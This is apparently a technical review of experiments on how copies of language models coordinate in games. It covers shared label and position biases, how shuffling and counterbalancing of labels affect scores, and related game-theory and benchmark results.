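The published scores vary mainly by type of game. In Chicken, each player wants to hold firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. In the public goods game, a contribution benefits both players but costs the contributor.

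| Game | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.86 to 1.00 | Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B close to the two hosted models |
| Stag Hunt | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for the same two |
| Public goods | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for the same two |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.2 to 0.65 for most |
| Chicken | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, most near 0 |
| Anti-coordination | 0.86 to 1.00 | below −0.5 for several |
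| Battle of the Sexes | 0.47 to 0.60 | mixed, down to −0.88 for Gemma 4 e4B |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven types. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict success.

Sinishaw and colleagues also found that scores were largely stable as the number of actions grew, but the averages don't all cover the same games, because Battle of the Sexes drops out after five actions. Gemma 4 e4B's average rises from 0.08 with five actions to 0.29 with six, mostly because it no longer includes Battle of the Sexes, the model's worst game.

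A positive score doesn't always require coordination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual betrayal, which scores 0. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that choose at random score +0.63. That is near the top of the range for most open-weight models, so a model could score "above Nash" in this game while ignoring the payoffs. The coordination and anti-coordination games are much better tests, because random choice scores about 0 in them if all the successful outcomes pay the same.

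A shared bias would produce the pattern in those two games, but so could unequal payoffs. The researchers chose payoff values that avoid accidental ties, so some games may have one action that pays more than the others. Two copies that both choose the highest-paying action will match in one game and collide in the other. This is a content preference, so rotating the labels would not remove it.

A shared bias explains the results of the team games less well. Two teams of two or three agents played six types of game, without the hosted models, which would have cost too much. In the coordination type, both teams earn more when similar shares of their members choose each action. A shared bias should help here, because it draws both teams to the same action. Yet with two actions, only DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B reached 0.13, and eight of the other nine models scored below the baseline. With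 three actions, Gemma 4 e4B's score fell to −0.12. Every model beat the baseline with two actions in only one type of game, where each team had to reach a target number of agents. The best score in that type fell from 0.59 with two actions to 0.24 with three.

### What rotating the labels removes

Sinishaw and colleagues translated the answers back to the original labels before scoring, but they do not say whether both copies in a trial saw the same rotation, and the remedy depends on that.

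The table shows the results for two copies that each choose the first of two listed options 90 per cent of the time. A preference for the letter A gives the same numbers if each copy's letters rotate in the same way.

| Rotations in each trial | Copies match | Score if matching pays | Score if differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both copies | 82% | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Drawn separately for each copy | 50% | 0 | 0 |
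| Always opposite | 18% | −0.64 | +0.64 |

A shared rotation hides the bias without removing it. Over many trials the copies choose each underlying action equally often, so their choices look unbiased, but within each trial they still tend to match. The label_bias measure also fails to detect the bias, because the score is +0.64 under every rotation, so its spread is 0.

The measure works better when the actions have different payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies that always choose the first listed action both cooperate under one shared rotation and both defect under the other. They score +1 and 0 respectively (if mutual cooperation has the highest joint payoff), and the difference between the scores shows the bias. The average alone, +0.5, looks like partial cooperation.

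Rotating the options separately for each copy removes the bias on average. With K options and every relative rotation equally likely, a preference for a position or letter leaves the chance of matching at exactly 1/K. But the average can take many trials to converge. Copies that always choose the first of two options score either +1 or −1 in each trial, so the standard error of a game's score is 0.29 after 12 trials and 0.18 after 30.

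### Whether the prompts told the copies apart

Sinishaw and colleagues say they queried two instances "as Players 1 and 2", but later attribute the poor anti-coordination scores to the agents having no player index to break the tie. The scores are still informative, although they do not print the prompts.

If the two prompts were identical, both copies chose their actions from the same probability distribution. In an anti-coordination game where every successful split pays the same, such copies can split no more often than random players, so they cannot score above 0, regardless of the number of actions. Unequal payoffs can raise this limit, but with two actions it stays below +0.5 because the copies split at most half the time. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, so its copies' prompts almost certainly differed in some systematic way.

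The copies may have used their player numbers to choose different actions. Two copies that both follow the rule "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 the second" will always choose differently. Two copies that always choose the first option could also end up with different actions if they saw the options in opposite rotations, but this habit would then have scored −1 in the coordination game, where GPT-5.6 Luna did well. If each copy's options were rotated separately at random, the habit would only have raised their score to the baseline on average.

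Battle of the Sexes gives a second clue. The paper's example gives the two players 3 and 2 for matching on one action, 2 and 3 for matching on the other, and nothing for a mismatch. With these payoffs, the baseline joint payoff is 2.4. Copies with identical prompts match at least half the time, so their joint payoff averages at least 2.5 and they can't score below 0. But Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. In a two-action game with these payoffs, that means the copies matched only about 6 per cent of the time, as they would if each usually chose its own favourite. Each player must know which payoffs are its own, so the two prompts in this game had to differ in some way.

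If the prompts in the anti-coordination game also included player numbers, the open-weight models failed because they didn't use those numbers to break the tie. This is plausible, since Yuan and colleagues found that naming copies Leader and Follower was not enough to make them divide a task. It would also mean that a stronger model can base a convention on the players' labels, while a weaker one responds only to the labels on the options.

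### Telling copies that they are copies

All the agents in these games knew that their counterparts ran the same model. There was no comparison group without this information, so the scores can't show whether it helped.

Hayler and colleagues made the comparison in their game with the animal and the lamp. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, while removing the wall deducts 5 points but guarantees a net 5. If copies share a convention, such as "light on means cat", they can earn the full 10. When the researchers told the models that their partner was an identical instance, the models relied on such a convention more, but they didn't have a consistent one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, went from removing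 the wall more than 95 per cent of the time to about half the time when they saw a dog.

A shared preference for "light on" would help in a game that rewards both players for naming the same lamp setting. This game instead requires a shared mapping from animals to signals, which a preference for one signal doesn't provide. If the light is always on, it carries no information about the animal, so the partner has to guess. When the animals are equally likely, guessing earns an average of 0 points, compared with 5 for the safe option.

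Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, and its copies coordinated successfully. In cross-play with GPT-5.2, coordination failed because GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean the dog. Each model's written reasoning presented its own choice as the natural one.

### People and models facing the same questions

Aharon and colleagues gave models the questions from an experiment that Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010. The experiment had about 50 human participants and used 14 questions from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. Each question lists options such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning and Saturday night, and comes in three versions. In the "pick" version, players choose an option and are paid regardless of what the other player does. In the "guess" version, they are paid for guessing a partner's choice, and in the "coordinate" version, both players are paid if their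 choices match. The models' prompts described the partner as another language model.

The pick version is a useful control because it gives agents no reason to coordinate, so any agreement comes from shared preferences or biases. The table shows the average NCI in the pick version, then in the coordinate version. The Llama column combines three 70B models, and the Qwen column combines two 72B models.

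| City and prompt | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, basic | 1.12 → 1.85 | 2.02 → 2.24 | 1.77 → 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, saliency | | 2.83 → 2.39 | 2.30 → 2.17 |
| Amsterdam, all-features | | 2.23 → 2.17 | 1.90 → 2.08 |
| Amsterdam, culture | | 2.34 → 2.59 | 2.98 → 2.80 |
| Nottingham, basic | 1.20 → 2.18 | 2.21 → 2.50 | 1.99 → 2.14 |
| Nottingham, saliency | | 2.24 → 2.29 | 2.02 → 1.69 |
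| Nottingham, all-features | | 1.87 → 2.05 | 1.74 → 1.77 |
| Nottingham, culture | | 2.48 → 2.66 | 2.47 → 2.31 |

When the task was to coordinate, the models given the basic prompt agreed about as much as people did, or more. But most of that agreement was already there when the models had no reason to agree. People changed their choices to suit the task far more than the models did. The instruction to coordinate raised the human index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while it raised Llama's by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cities.

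A high index for the models in the pick version is unsurprising, because fifty people have different tastes, while repeated runs of one model resemble asking one person many times. The researchers also merged the answers within each family before computing the index, so about two-thirds of the pairs in the Llama column and half in the Qwen column compare different models. The index for copies of a single model could be higher.

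The difference between the tasks is clear in a question that offers a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People reached an NCI of 1.46 when picking and 4.33 when coordinating, mostly on money. The models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when coordinating, most often on chocolate.

### What the added prompts changed

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the basic prompt. In the "saliency" prompt, they recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. In the "all-features" prompt, they described four ways an option can stand out and ranked them by priority. An option may be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the centre of the set, or an extreme. In the "culture" prompt, they placed the model in Amsterdam or Nottingham and asked for a choice that suits a person from there.

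The culture prompt raised the index in every row of the table. In three of the four comparisons, it raised the index more in the pick version than in the coordinate version, so it mainly concentrated the models' preferences. In the guess and coordinate versions, the prompt also changed the partner from another language model to a person from the same city, so its effect there could come from the cultural cue, the new partner or both.

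Saliency helped in Amsterdam but lowered both families' coordinate scores in Nottingham. The all-features prompt had little effect in Amsterdam and lowered the coordinate scores in Nottingham.

These averages don't show how large the effects were on some questions. In the question about times of the week, nearly every run with the culture prompt chose Saturday night, with NCIs between 4.67 and 4.78 out of 5. The culture prompt didn't help on a question that offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People chose Florida, while models with the basic prompt took the first item almost every time. With the saliency prompt, almost all of the models chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Their NCI was then 4.96 when picking and 2.86 when coordinating, where people had scored 2.88.

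A rule can help copies of a model agree with each other without helping them agree with people. In the question about prizes, saliency raised the models' coordinate score from 2.71 to 3.25 because many of them chose "win nothing", the only option without a prize.

### The first item as a focal point

Aharon and colleagues varied GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort and found no clear gain in coordination. Some of its long deliberations still ended at the first item. Models often explained that another language model would probably choose the first item too. The researchers consider this heuristic largely uninformative, but the first item is an excellent focal point if both players see the list in the same order, and useless if their orders differ.

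The researchers used three random orders for each question, with 30 runs per order, to keep the order from influencing the results. They do not state whether they computed the index within each order or pooled all 90 answers, and how well the method worked depends on which they did.

A model that always takes the first of five items gives the same answer every time within each order, so its NCI is 5, the highest possible value. If the answers from three orders are pooled and each order begins with a different item, each of those three items gets 30 answers and the NCI is 1.63. If two of the orders begin with the same item, the NCI is 2.75. The average pooled NCI over all possible sets of three random orders is 2.30.

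Three orders are too few to remove a position bias, even with pooling, because about a third of the pairs still share the same order. A model that always took the first item would average 2.30 in the Nottingham coordinate task, which is above the human average of 2.18 and between Qwen's 2.14 and Llama's 2.50. On several questions the models clearly did not always take the first item, but a score in this range is still weak evidence that a model has found a focal point in the meaning of the options.

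The index within each order gives the chance that copies match when they read identical prompts, and the pooled index gives that chance when each copy gets one of the three orders at random. To remove the position bias, an experimenter can count only pairs of answers from different orders. The model that always takes the first item then matches in one pair out of five on average, for an NCI of 1, while a model that always chooses Saturday night still scores 5.

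Pairing models with people is another check, because people rarely use the first-item rule. Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-oss-120B with human answers. In the Nottingham coordinate task, the index for the mixed answers was lower than for people alone by 0.87 with the basic prompt, 1.04 with the saliency prompt and 0.49 with the culture prompt.

The models did better with people in a bargaining game on a nine-by-nine board, where each player's square and several valuable discs have fixed positions. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If they agree, the owner of that square gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of people earned 51.5 points together on average. When a GPT-oss model took one side against recorded human choices, the joint total was 60.8, close to the 65.6 earned by a simple rule that assigns each disc to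 the nearer square. Distance on the board is part of the game's content, so both players could use it without sharing a habit about names or lists.

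## How to shuffle labels and orders while keeping the agents symmetric

Shuffling the options separately for each copy removes the effect of a shared bias, but it gives the copies different prompts. Whether the copies still count as interchangeable depends on which of three meanings of symmetry the experimenter uses.

- Identical text: in every trial, the agents read the same prompt word for word.
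- Same distribution: the prompts may differ within a trial, but each agent is equally likely to get any given prompt.
- Outcome symmetry: exchanging the agents leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. If the first agent chooses X and the second Y in 20 per cent of trials, the reverse also happens in 20 per cent.

If copies of one model run with the same settings and choose without communicating, giving them identical text guarantees both the same prompt distribution and outcome symmetry. The same prompt distribution alone does not guarantee outcome symmetry. Suppose three options are arranged in a circle, and a program always starts the second copy's list one step after the first copy's. Over many trials, both copies see each list equally often. But if both always take the first item, the second copy always ends up one step ahead of the first, and the reverse never happens. Drawing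 the two prompts independently prevents this.

An experiment on superrationality needs to give the agents identical prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues explain superrationality as the idea that an agent can predict its counterpart's move by reasoning about itself, because it knows that the other reasons the same way. If the prompts differ, an agent can follow this argument correctly and still predict the wrong move.

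An experiment on whether copies can divide a task without help can give them identical prompts or prompts drawn independently from the same distribution. In both cases, the limit that Yuan and colleagues proved applies, so two copies choosing between two options differ at most half the time on average. Copies can exceed this limit if their prompts have the same distribution but are not independent. Suppose a program gives each copy a random number and shows both numbers to both copies. Neither copy has a special position, yet the rule "the lower number takes option A" lets them choose different options unless the numbers tie.

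Outcome symmetry is enough for a contest between two models or two sides of a debate. The contestants are supposed to differ, so the design only has to ensure that two equally good ones would do equally well.

### Six ways to handle names and orders

The simplest remedy is to replace A and B with fixed labels that have no conventional order, such as Q and M. This keeps the agents' prompts identical, but the labels are neutral only for the model and prompt tested. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran naming games with Q and M as the only names. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose Q in 49.2 per cent of 10,000 trials, but the labels were no longer neutral once the prompt contained a history. After two mismatches in which the model had played M and then Q, it went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time. When it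 had played Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

Shuffling is the main alternative to fixed labels. A shared shuffle draws a new labelling or order for each trial and gives it to every agent, while an independent shuffle draws separately for each agent. An experimenter can combine them. Ashery and colleagues reshuffled the list of names for each player at every interaction but used the same letters as names for everyone. Agents therefore couldn't match simply by picking the first item, but they could still build a convention around a shared letter.

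An experimenter can also keep player names from distinguishing the agents by calling every agent "Player 1" in its own prompt. In *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) imagine two players who each ask a different game theorist for advice. Each adviser will most likely write the game down with the client as player 1, so that name cannot be used to tell the players apart. The example prompt that Ashery and colleagues print would work the same way if every agent received it, since each agent would be asked what Player 1 should pick and would see its partner's past choices listed under Player 2.

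Self-referring names produce identical prompts only if both agents have the same payoff table. In Battle of the Sexes, the agents prefer different meeting places, so their payoff tables must differ if A means the same place in both prompts. If A means each agent's favourite place, the prompts are identical, but A refers to a different place for each agent. Two copies of a model that each choose A 90 per cent of the time then meet in only 18 per cent of trials.

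Another option is to assign the names Player 1 and Player 2 at random. This gives both agents the same distribution of prompts and balances any advantage of a name over many trials. The names still differ within each trial, so two copies of one model can use them to choose different options. If nothing else distinguishes the copies, random assignment is no better than fixed assignment, because swapping identical copies changes nothing.

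A role swap is more useful when the agents differ. The experimenter reruns the trial with only the seats exchanged. Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score of two models as the average over both assignments of roles. Suppose model X beats model Y 7 points to 3 as Player 1 and loses 4 to 6 as Player 2. X averages 5.5 points and Y averages 4.5, while Player 1 averages 6.5 and Player 2 averages 3.5. Most of X's 4-point lead in the first run came from its seat. Averages can hide a model that does well in only one seat, so the results for each seat are worth publishing too.

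| Remedy | Bias it removes | Symmetry it keeps | Can agents still coordinate through labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neutral labels | Label bias, if tests confirm that the labels are neutral; not position bias | Identical text | Yes |
| Shared shuffle | Any option's average advantage from its name or place; not the extra matching | Identical text within each trial | Yes |
| Independent shuffle | The same advantage, and the extra matching on average | Same distribution and outcome symmetry | Not through whatever the shuffle covers |
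| "Player 1" for every agent | Differences between agents due to player names | Identical text, if the game looks the same from both seats | Through option labels, but not player names |
| Random assignment of names | Any agent's average advantage from its name | Same distribution and outcome symmetry | Yes, including through player names |
| Role swap | Any agent's average advantage from its seat | Outcome symmetry over the two runs together | Yes |

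### What the two shuffles show together

The two copies from the opening trial each choose A 90 per cent of the time. Giving both the same shuffle leaves their matching rate at 82 per cent, and shuffling independently for each copy lowers it to 50 per cent.

Neither shuffle reduces agreement based on content. Suppose A and B stand for two meeting places, the main entrance and room 14, and each copy chooses the main entrance 90 per cent of the time, whichever label it has. The copies then meet in 82 per cent of trials with either shuffle.

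Most models will have some mixture of the two preferences. Let a be the probability that a copy chooses the main entrance when its name is A, and b the probability when its name is B. Then

P(match, shared shuffle) − P(match, independent shuffle) = (a − b)² / 2.

If the copies have only a label preference, for example with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the gap is 0.32. If they have only a content preference, a = b and the gap is zero. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the copies match in 70 per cent of trials with a shared shuffle and 68 per cent with an independent one, so labels account for only 2 percentage points of the matching rate.

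The same reasoning applies to more options and to shuffled orders. For each option, the experimenter computes the variance, across arrangements, in the probability of choosing it. The gap is the sum of these variances, so it estimates how much of the matching rate depends on labels or order, under the following assumptions.

- Each copy makes one private choice. Messages and past rounds let a shuffle change what agents learn as well as how they answer, and Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can amplify, create or reverse a single agent's preference.
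- The two conditions use the same wording and the same arrangements in equal proportions.
- The experimenter scores matches by the underlying option, and the labels say nothing about payoffs.
- The shuffle covers every label and order of interest. If the list of options is shuffled but the payoff lines stay in a fixed order, agreement based on the payoff lines will look like agreement on content.

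The gap could arise because the copies used the labels from habit or because they deliberately used them as a focal point. Also running both conditions in a "pick" version, with no reward for matching, helps to separate these explanations, because only deliberate use makes the gap larger when matching is rewarded.

Comparing matching rates directly is an inefficient way to find a small label effect. Detecting the 2-point gap four times in five would take about 8,400 trials in each condition, while the 20-point difference between a and b that causes it could be detected with fewer than 200 answers from single copies. When the choices are private, the experimenter can estimate a and b and calculate the gap from them.

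The gap is negative for two models with opposite label preferences, because an independent shuffle raises their matching rate. If each model chooses its favourite letter 90 per cent of the time, the rate rises from 18 to 50 per cent. Aharon and colleagues warn about a related problem, in which individually competent models fail to coordinate because different options are salient to different models.

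### The theory of coordination without common labels

Economists studied independent labels long before anyone tested language models. In the setting of Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, an adviser must give equal probability to options that nothing distinguishes. If four players sit around a table with four identical objects and win only by all choosing the same one, the adviser can do no better than recommend that each player choose at random, which succeeds one time in 64.

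A single distinguishing feature changes this. Suppose two players get 12 dollars each for matching on any of three objects and x dollars each for matching on the fourth. If both choose at random among the three, they each earn 12/3 = 4 dollars on average, so both should choose the fourth if x is more than 4. An object with a unique shape works too, even if neither player has seen the shape before. If two objects have one shape and two have another, the shapes help only when the players already agree on which shape comes first.

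*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) asks what players can do if they repeat the game, and *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes the model in detail. The players have no common names for their actions, so a strategy must treat indistinguishable actions alike, and indistinguishable players must use the same strategy. Haller and Crawford call such strategies attainable and look for the best of them.

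With two actions, the players choose at random until they match and then repeat the choices that matched. They have a three-in-four chance of matching by the second round. With three actions, they can be certain of matching by then. Each player chooses at random in the first round. If they miss, each rules out its own first choice and the action that would have matched its partner's. The remaining action is the same for both players, so they can identify it without a name and choose it from then on.

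Goyal and Janssen object that rationality alone does not tell players how to use a precedent. With two actions, players can keep matching if both repeat the successful action or if both switch back and forth. If one repeats and the other switches, their actions don't match. This problem does not arise with three actions, because a player who wanted to switch would have two other actions and no way to choose between them. It arises again with four actions and with six or more.

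Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, based a training method on the assumption that players share no labels. In their lever game, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1 in training, but an agent from another training run may settle on a different one. Players who choose among the nine at random average 0.11 points. They can score 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both identify without a shared label.

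Other-play finds this solution by maximising

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In practice, each agent trains in its own random relabelling of the game, which is an independent shuffle. The formula relabels only one agent because giving both agents the same relabelling has no effect on the score. This is also why a shared shuffle leaves the matching rate at 0.82.

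Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about colour or number. They shuffled the colours separately for each agent during training. When agents from separate training runs played together, other-play raised their average score from 2.5 to 15.3 out of 25. Agents playing with their training partners stayed at about 24. With a stronger training method, the average for separately trained agents rose from 17.7 to 22.1.

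They also had 20 members of a board-game club play with an other-play agent and an earlier self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, and the order of the agents alternated between participants. Matching the decks removes the luck of the deal, much as a role swap removes the advantage of a seat. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 decks and worse on 3.

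Shuffling removes only the conventions that depend on the shuffled labels. Some agents trained with other-play still learned private codes. One used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, though *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) shows a way to learn them.

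Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave the first formal definition of the problem that other-play tries to solve. In their label-free coordination game, each developer receives the same game, but with the players, actions, observations and states randomly renamed for that developer. Each developer trains a whole team on that version and contributes one member to a joint team. The score is the joint team's average over all the random namings. Because player names are random, a strategy cannot rely on being Player 1 unless something in the game itself distinguishes that player.

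They proved that other-play can fail at this game, using an example with the same ambiguity that Goyal and Janssen had pointed out. Two agents each pull one of two levers, twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. They earn 1 point each time they pick the same lever and lose 1 point each time they don't. Both agents can choose at random in the first round and, if they match, either both repeat their choices or both switch. Both plans average 0.5 points, so other-play doesn't favor either, and some training runs learn to repeat while others learn to switch. When an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, they average −0.5 points.

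Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule for breaking ties. Each developer trains several teams, scores their typical games with a randomly generated function that all developers share, and keeps the team with the highest score. They proved that this is optimal in the label-free game. But a shared random function is itself an arbitrary convention, which independent labels were supposed to rule out. They concluded that the formal game does not capture the original aim, and proposed letting developers agree on general ideas but not on code, parameters or random seeds.

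Copies of one language model share all their parameters, so shuffling labels independently for each copy removes their common labels but not any common habit for breaking ties. In Ashery and colleagues' naming games, for example, Llama 3.1 repeated a successful name 99.4 per cent of the time, so its copies almost never faced the choice between repeating and switching. Success with independent labels therefore does not show that a model could coordinate with an agent from another developer.

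In a second example from Treutlein and colleagues, two agents have identical tasks in the first two rounds, but one of them has an extra task in a third round. Other-play learns to use this difference in the second round, by having one particular agent change levers after a miss. A detail in one agent's prompt can break the symmetry in the same way, even if it is irrelevant to the choice at hand.

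### What the agents know, and what they say to each other

In the lever game, choosing the 0.9 lever makes sense only for an agent that knows its partner has different labels. If both agents see the same labels, they can both pull the first lever worth 1 point and score 1 every time. If the experimenter shuffles the levers independently for each agent without telling them, the same agents average 0.11. Their low score shows that they relied on the order, but it is not evidence of poor reasoning, since they didn't know about the shuffle.

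A silent shuffle therefore measures how much agents rely on labels, while an announced shuffle tests whether they can find something else to coordinate on. The announcement itself can also change the agents' choices, so every prompt in both the shuffled and unshuffled conditions should contain the same sentence, such as "Your partner may see these options under different names or in a different order." This sentence is true in both conditions if the experimenter mixes them at random.

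Agents may rely on label order even when they know about the problem. Hayler and colleagues explained cross-play to their agents and asked them to maximise their cross-play scores. Agents that wrote a complete program for both players still relied heavily on alphabetical and similar orderings, and often disagreed about which ordering to use. In the game with the animal and the lamp, some listed "on" before "off" and paired the cat with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with "off".

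Independent labels also occur outside experiments. Hayler and colleagues point out that two agents may read the same website in different languages. Cat comes before dog in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German, so a rule based on alphabetical order would give the two agents opposite results.

When agents share labels, however, using them can be the best policy. In one small card game, the programs all used alphabetical order to pair the cards with the actions, and achieved nearly perfect cross-play scores. Algorithms that cannot use labels choose a safe option in that game and score lower. Shuffling labels independently for each agent would hide this success, so it is the wrong test for agents that will share labels in deployment.

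Independent labels are most misleading when agents can talk. Suppose A means the main entrance to one agent and room 14 to the other. They discuss where to meet, agree on "option A", and go to different places. With two options and independent labels, agents that always agree on a letter will meet in only half the trials, the same as if they chose at random. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that communication did not help.

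Goyal and Janssen describe a stranger version of this problem. One player calls the two actions TOP and BOTTOM, and the other calls them TOTTOM and BOP, words that swap meanings after a certain time. If the players match once and both decide to repeat their action, they fail to match after the swap, and each could accuse the other of having changed. An experiment that draws new labels for every round creates the same confusion if the agents' memory contains the old labels.

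A shared shuffle is safer for experiments with communication because it avoids these problems. If the agents have separate shuffles, the program that passes messages between them can translate each label into the reader's version. This works for "option A" but can miss phrases such as "the first one" or "the one that comes first in the alphabet". Player names also need translation if each agent's prompt calls that agent "Player 1", because "Player 1 should go first" then refers to the sender in the sender's prompt and to the reader in the reader's prompt.

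### How many runs counterbalancing needs

Full counterbalancing of K options takes K! × K! prompts, or 576 for four options. If two agents get independent arrangements, that number is squared, giving 331,776 combinations for four options. Swapping the names Player 1 and Player 2 doubles the total.

A Latin square reduces this number enormously. It is a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. If the rows are prompts and the columns are places in the list, one Latin square balances the options across places. A second square can assign the letters so that each option also gets each letter once. For the options W, X, Y and Z, four prompts are enough:

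| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A: W | B: X | C: Y | D: Z |
| Prompt 2 | C: X | D: W | A: Z | B: Y |
| Prompt 3 | D: Y | C: Z | B: W | A: X |
| Prompt 4 | B: Z | A: Y | D: X | C: W |

Each option appears once in each place and once with each letter, and each letter appears once in each place. Each option also comes before every other option in exactly two prompts, which simple rotation does not achieve. No suitable pair of squares exists for two options, so two-option questions still need all four prompts of the crossed design.

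The four prompts include only 16 of the 64 possible combinations of option, letter and place. They can show the average effects of letters and places, but they give little information about whether a model favours A only when A comes first. If a pilot study finds such a pattern, the 16-prompt design, which combines every rotation of the letters with every rotation of the order, is safer.

For two agents, the four prompts make a grid of 16 pairs. The four diagonal pairs, in which both agents have the same prompt, form the shared-shuffle condition. All 16 pairs, weighted equally, form the independent-shuffle condition. With 30 repeats of each pair, the experiment takes 480 trials, or 960 if the agents also exchange player names. If the agents choose once and in private, the experimenter can instead collect answers from single copies under each prompt and pair them afterwards.

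## Prompts and roles that help agents agree or divide the work

Shuffling can measure or cancel a shared bias, but it doesn't give agents a way to coordinate. A prompt might help them do so by assigning roles, giving them a rule for choosing, or warning them against habits that a partner may not share. Some prompts that help agents choose the same option also stop them from dividing several options among themselves.

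### Why identical agents need some difference

Two identical agents that act at the same moment, from identical prompts and without randomness, always make the same choice. If they needed to choose differently, both see the same failure and revise in the same way, so more rounds don't help. The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic procedure can break such a tie. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which language-model agents on a ring choose between two colours, leaves deterministic greedy algorithms out of its baselines because they provably fail at this task.

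The problem can arise even when the agents want to make the same choice. In one game that Hayler and colleagues used, two players have ten rounds to pull the same one of five levers, and each sees the levers numbered in its own random order. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program that starts on its own lever 1, then moves to its partner's lever if that lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stays. When two copies of this program miss in the first round, each sees the other on a lever numbered above 1, so they swap levers. Each then sees the other on lever 1, so both stay and never match. They succeed only if they start on the same lever, which happens one time in five and gives an average of 2 points out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.3 when they played themselves. The same program does much better with one by DeepSeek V3.2 that copies its partner's last lever after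 every miss. After the first swap, one agent stays while the other moves, and they match from the third round on.

Randomness can help otherwise identical agents act differently if they can use it. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained small neural networks, not language models, on a game that rewards two agents only when they choose different actions. Each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, and its network ignores any agent with a lower number. The numbers act as temporary ranks. With them, the agents learned to succeed every time, while deterministic agents succeeded half the time. In a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, replacing the ranks with unstructured noise cut the win rate to zero.

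*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, they deadlock and nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously, they deadlocked in 25 per cent of episodes with GPT-5.2 and 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13 per cent for agents that acted at random. When the agents took turns, neither model deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60 per cent of episodes, largely because its agents waited too much.

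In the dining philosophers problem, two prompts each cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90 per cent to zero in 20 episodes. One told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. The other, which doesn't rely on the agents' numbers, told every philosopher to wait a turn or two at random before grabbing a fork. Three rounds of messages before each action also eliminated deadlocks, but with a single round the rate was still 87 per cent, probably because agents that all write at once can all announce the same plan.

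### DivvyBench

Yuan and colleagues built the DivvyBench benchmark to test the same agents on both dividing up targets and meeting at the same one. To succeed in an episode, two agents must collect eight balls within ten steps, choosing at the same time and without communicating. They collect a light ball only if exactly one of them reaches for it, and a heavy ball only if both do. With perfect coordination, this takes four steps when all the balls are light, eight when all are heavy, and six when there are four of each. Two other scenarios use the same rules but replace the balls with areas to survey or rooms to search.

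The agents in the main experiments were copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its separate thinking mode switched off. At temperature 0, copies with identical prompts completed no episodes with light balls. Calling one copy Leader and the other Follower didn't help. Each copy's prompt then stated its role, but nothing in the prompt connected "Leader" with a particular ball, so both copies kept reaching for the same one.

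A higher temperature makes the copies choose different balls on some steps. Even if they chose evenly among the remaining balls, they would finish in the minimum four steps with probability at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27. But they would complete about 98 per cent of episodes within the ten-step budget, which leaves room for six collisions. Language models do far worse because their sampling still favours the same few balls. With a general reasoning prompt, role labels and a temperature of 0.7, they completed 41 per cent of episodes with light targets. Random sampling also makes heavy balls harder to collect, because the agents have to choose the same one.

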